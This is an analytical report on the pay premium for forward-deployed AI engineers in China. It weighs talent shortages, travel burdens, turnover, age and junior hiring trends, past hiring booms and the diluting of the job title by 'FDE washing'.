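In-house hiring may support the highest salaries more than ordinary ones. JC Christian, president of Christian & Timbers, told IT Brew that the fastest method is to hire one person who has done the job before and can train the company's best existing staff. A company that takes this advice pays a lot for one engineer and then trains its own staff instead of competing for more.

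Chinese examples are scarce. The clearest is Ram, who moved from an ordinary IT job to serving the business departments of a consumer brand. Transfers like that meet the company's need without raising anyone else's pay. Xiao's gym-chain client, Supermonkey, shows a different kind of demand. Its chief executive uses an AI coding agent to manage much of the company and won't hire people who are worse at AI. This policy favours applicants with AI skills in any job, but it doesn't require a forward-deployed engineer.

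Xiao sees wider interest than a year ago, when mainly the largest companies and a few far-sighted entrepreneurs were investing in AI staff. Companies in every industry now ask what kind of AI staff they need, but he thinks the great majority haven't worked it out. Some will presumably decide to train their own staff or wait for a better product. George Wang, the personnel manager in Beijing, told the South China Morning Post that employers strongly want programmers who know AI, can work on every layer of a piece of software and have built agents, Báo Mới reports.

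According to 최, people in the industry expect the shortage of AI talent in China to last at least three years. The forecast covers every kind of AI work and includes no supporting calculation. It is more believable for experienced forward-deployed engineers than for beginners, because gaining experience takes several projects, each lasting months.

### Travel and turnover

Part of the premium compensates engineers for the discomfort of working away from home, and that part should last even when candidates become plentiful. Lin Ze, who spends more than 20 days in most months at customers' sites, earns about 40% more than similar back-end developers. If those developers work 45 hours a week and Lin's work and travel take 55, the premium per hour is only about 15%. Employers who cut it much would struggle to find engineers willing to travel.

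Nobody appears to have published average hours or resignation rates for forward-deployed engineers in China. Engineers who spoke to reporters described heavy travel and customers who want faults fixed on the spot, but they were still in the job, so these accounts exclude people who had left.

American accounts give some reasons why engineers might leave. Gergely describes a developer who quit after four weeks because the job involved managing customer projects and no software development. Thomas Baucom, a forward-deployed engineer at Superhuman, enjoys the variety but told IT Brew that the schedule would be the worst possible for somebody who wants routine. Such turnover supports pay in the short run because employers have to replace the people who leave. But it may also persuade customers to choose products that don't need an engineer on site.

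### Older workers and beginners

Chinese technology companies have a reputation for discarding programmers at 35. During the mobile internet boom, they laid off older developers first because they wanted stamina and speed. 최 reports that this is changing. Agents now do the repetitive coding, so employers value people over 35 who understand how an industry works.

The argument makes sense for forward-deployed engineers. Someone who has spent ten years around insurance claims will notice a missing rule faster than a brilliant 25-year-old. But 최 gives no figures for hiring by age, and the advertisements only partly support the argument. Some carmakers and energy companies ask for long industry experience, but most forward-deployed engineers at the large technology companies have two to five years' experience. An older study, *China's AI Workforce*, by the American research centre CSET, found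 that most Chinese AI vacancies were for junior staff and that many asked for fresh graduates. CSET suggested that this could reflect the "9-9-6" working week, from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week. Spending twenty days a month away from home would also rule out many parents, whatever their experience.

Beginners may have a harder time than experienced engineers. The junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% to 9% as its teams gave more coding and bug-finding to Claude, according to Financial Express. If Chinese companies cut junior posts in the same way, fewer graduates will get the few years of programming experience that ByteDance requires of a forward-deployed engineer. That would hurt graduates now, and could make experienced engineers scarcer and better paid a few years later.

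### What earlier booms can tell us

China's earlier AI booms are a weak guide to whether the high pay will last, because no published data seems to track pay for one AI job from the start of a boom until after its end. Maimai's figures show that a surge in vacancies doesn't always bring a large pay premium. In 2025, algorithm engineers working on AI-generated content earned only 18% more than other algorithm engineers, according to CoinGeek's *Demand for AI talent in China surged 543% in 2025*.

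Demand from technology companies can also fall. Global Neighbours' *AI Hiring Thaw Helps Relieve Tech Talent Glut in China* describes the hiring of 2025 as a possible thaw after several "cold winters" since the start of the pandemic. Hundreds of thousands of computer science graduates still faced a difficult market that year. ByteDance's offers depend on its willingness to keep spending on business customers, and it could lower its salary range from one year to the next.

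Average pay for the title could fall even if nobody takes a cut. Gartner's Mukul Saha told IT Brew that some firms already sell ordinary consulting as forward-deployed engineering, a practice Gartner calls "FDE washing". If 100 engineers earn 500,000 yuan each and employers give the title to another 100 people who earn 250,000, the average drops to 375,000. Comparing offers from the same employer for the same experience, such as ByteDance's range for engineers with three years of software development, would therefore be a better test of whether the premium is shrinking.
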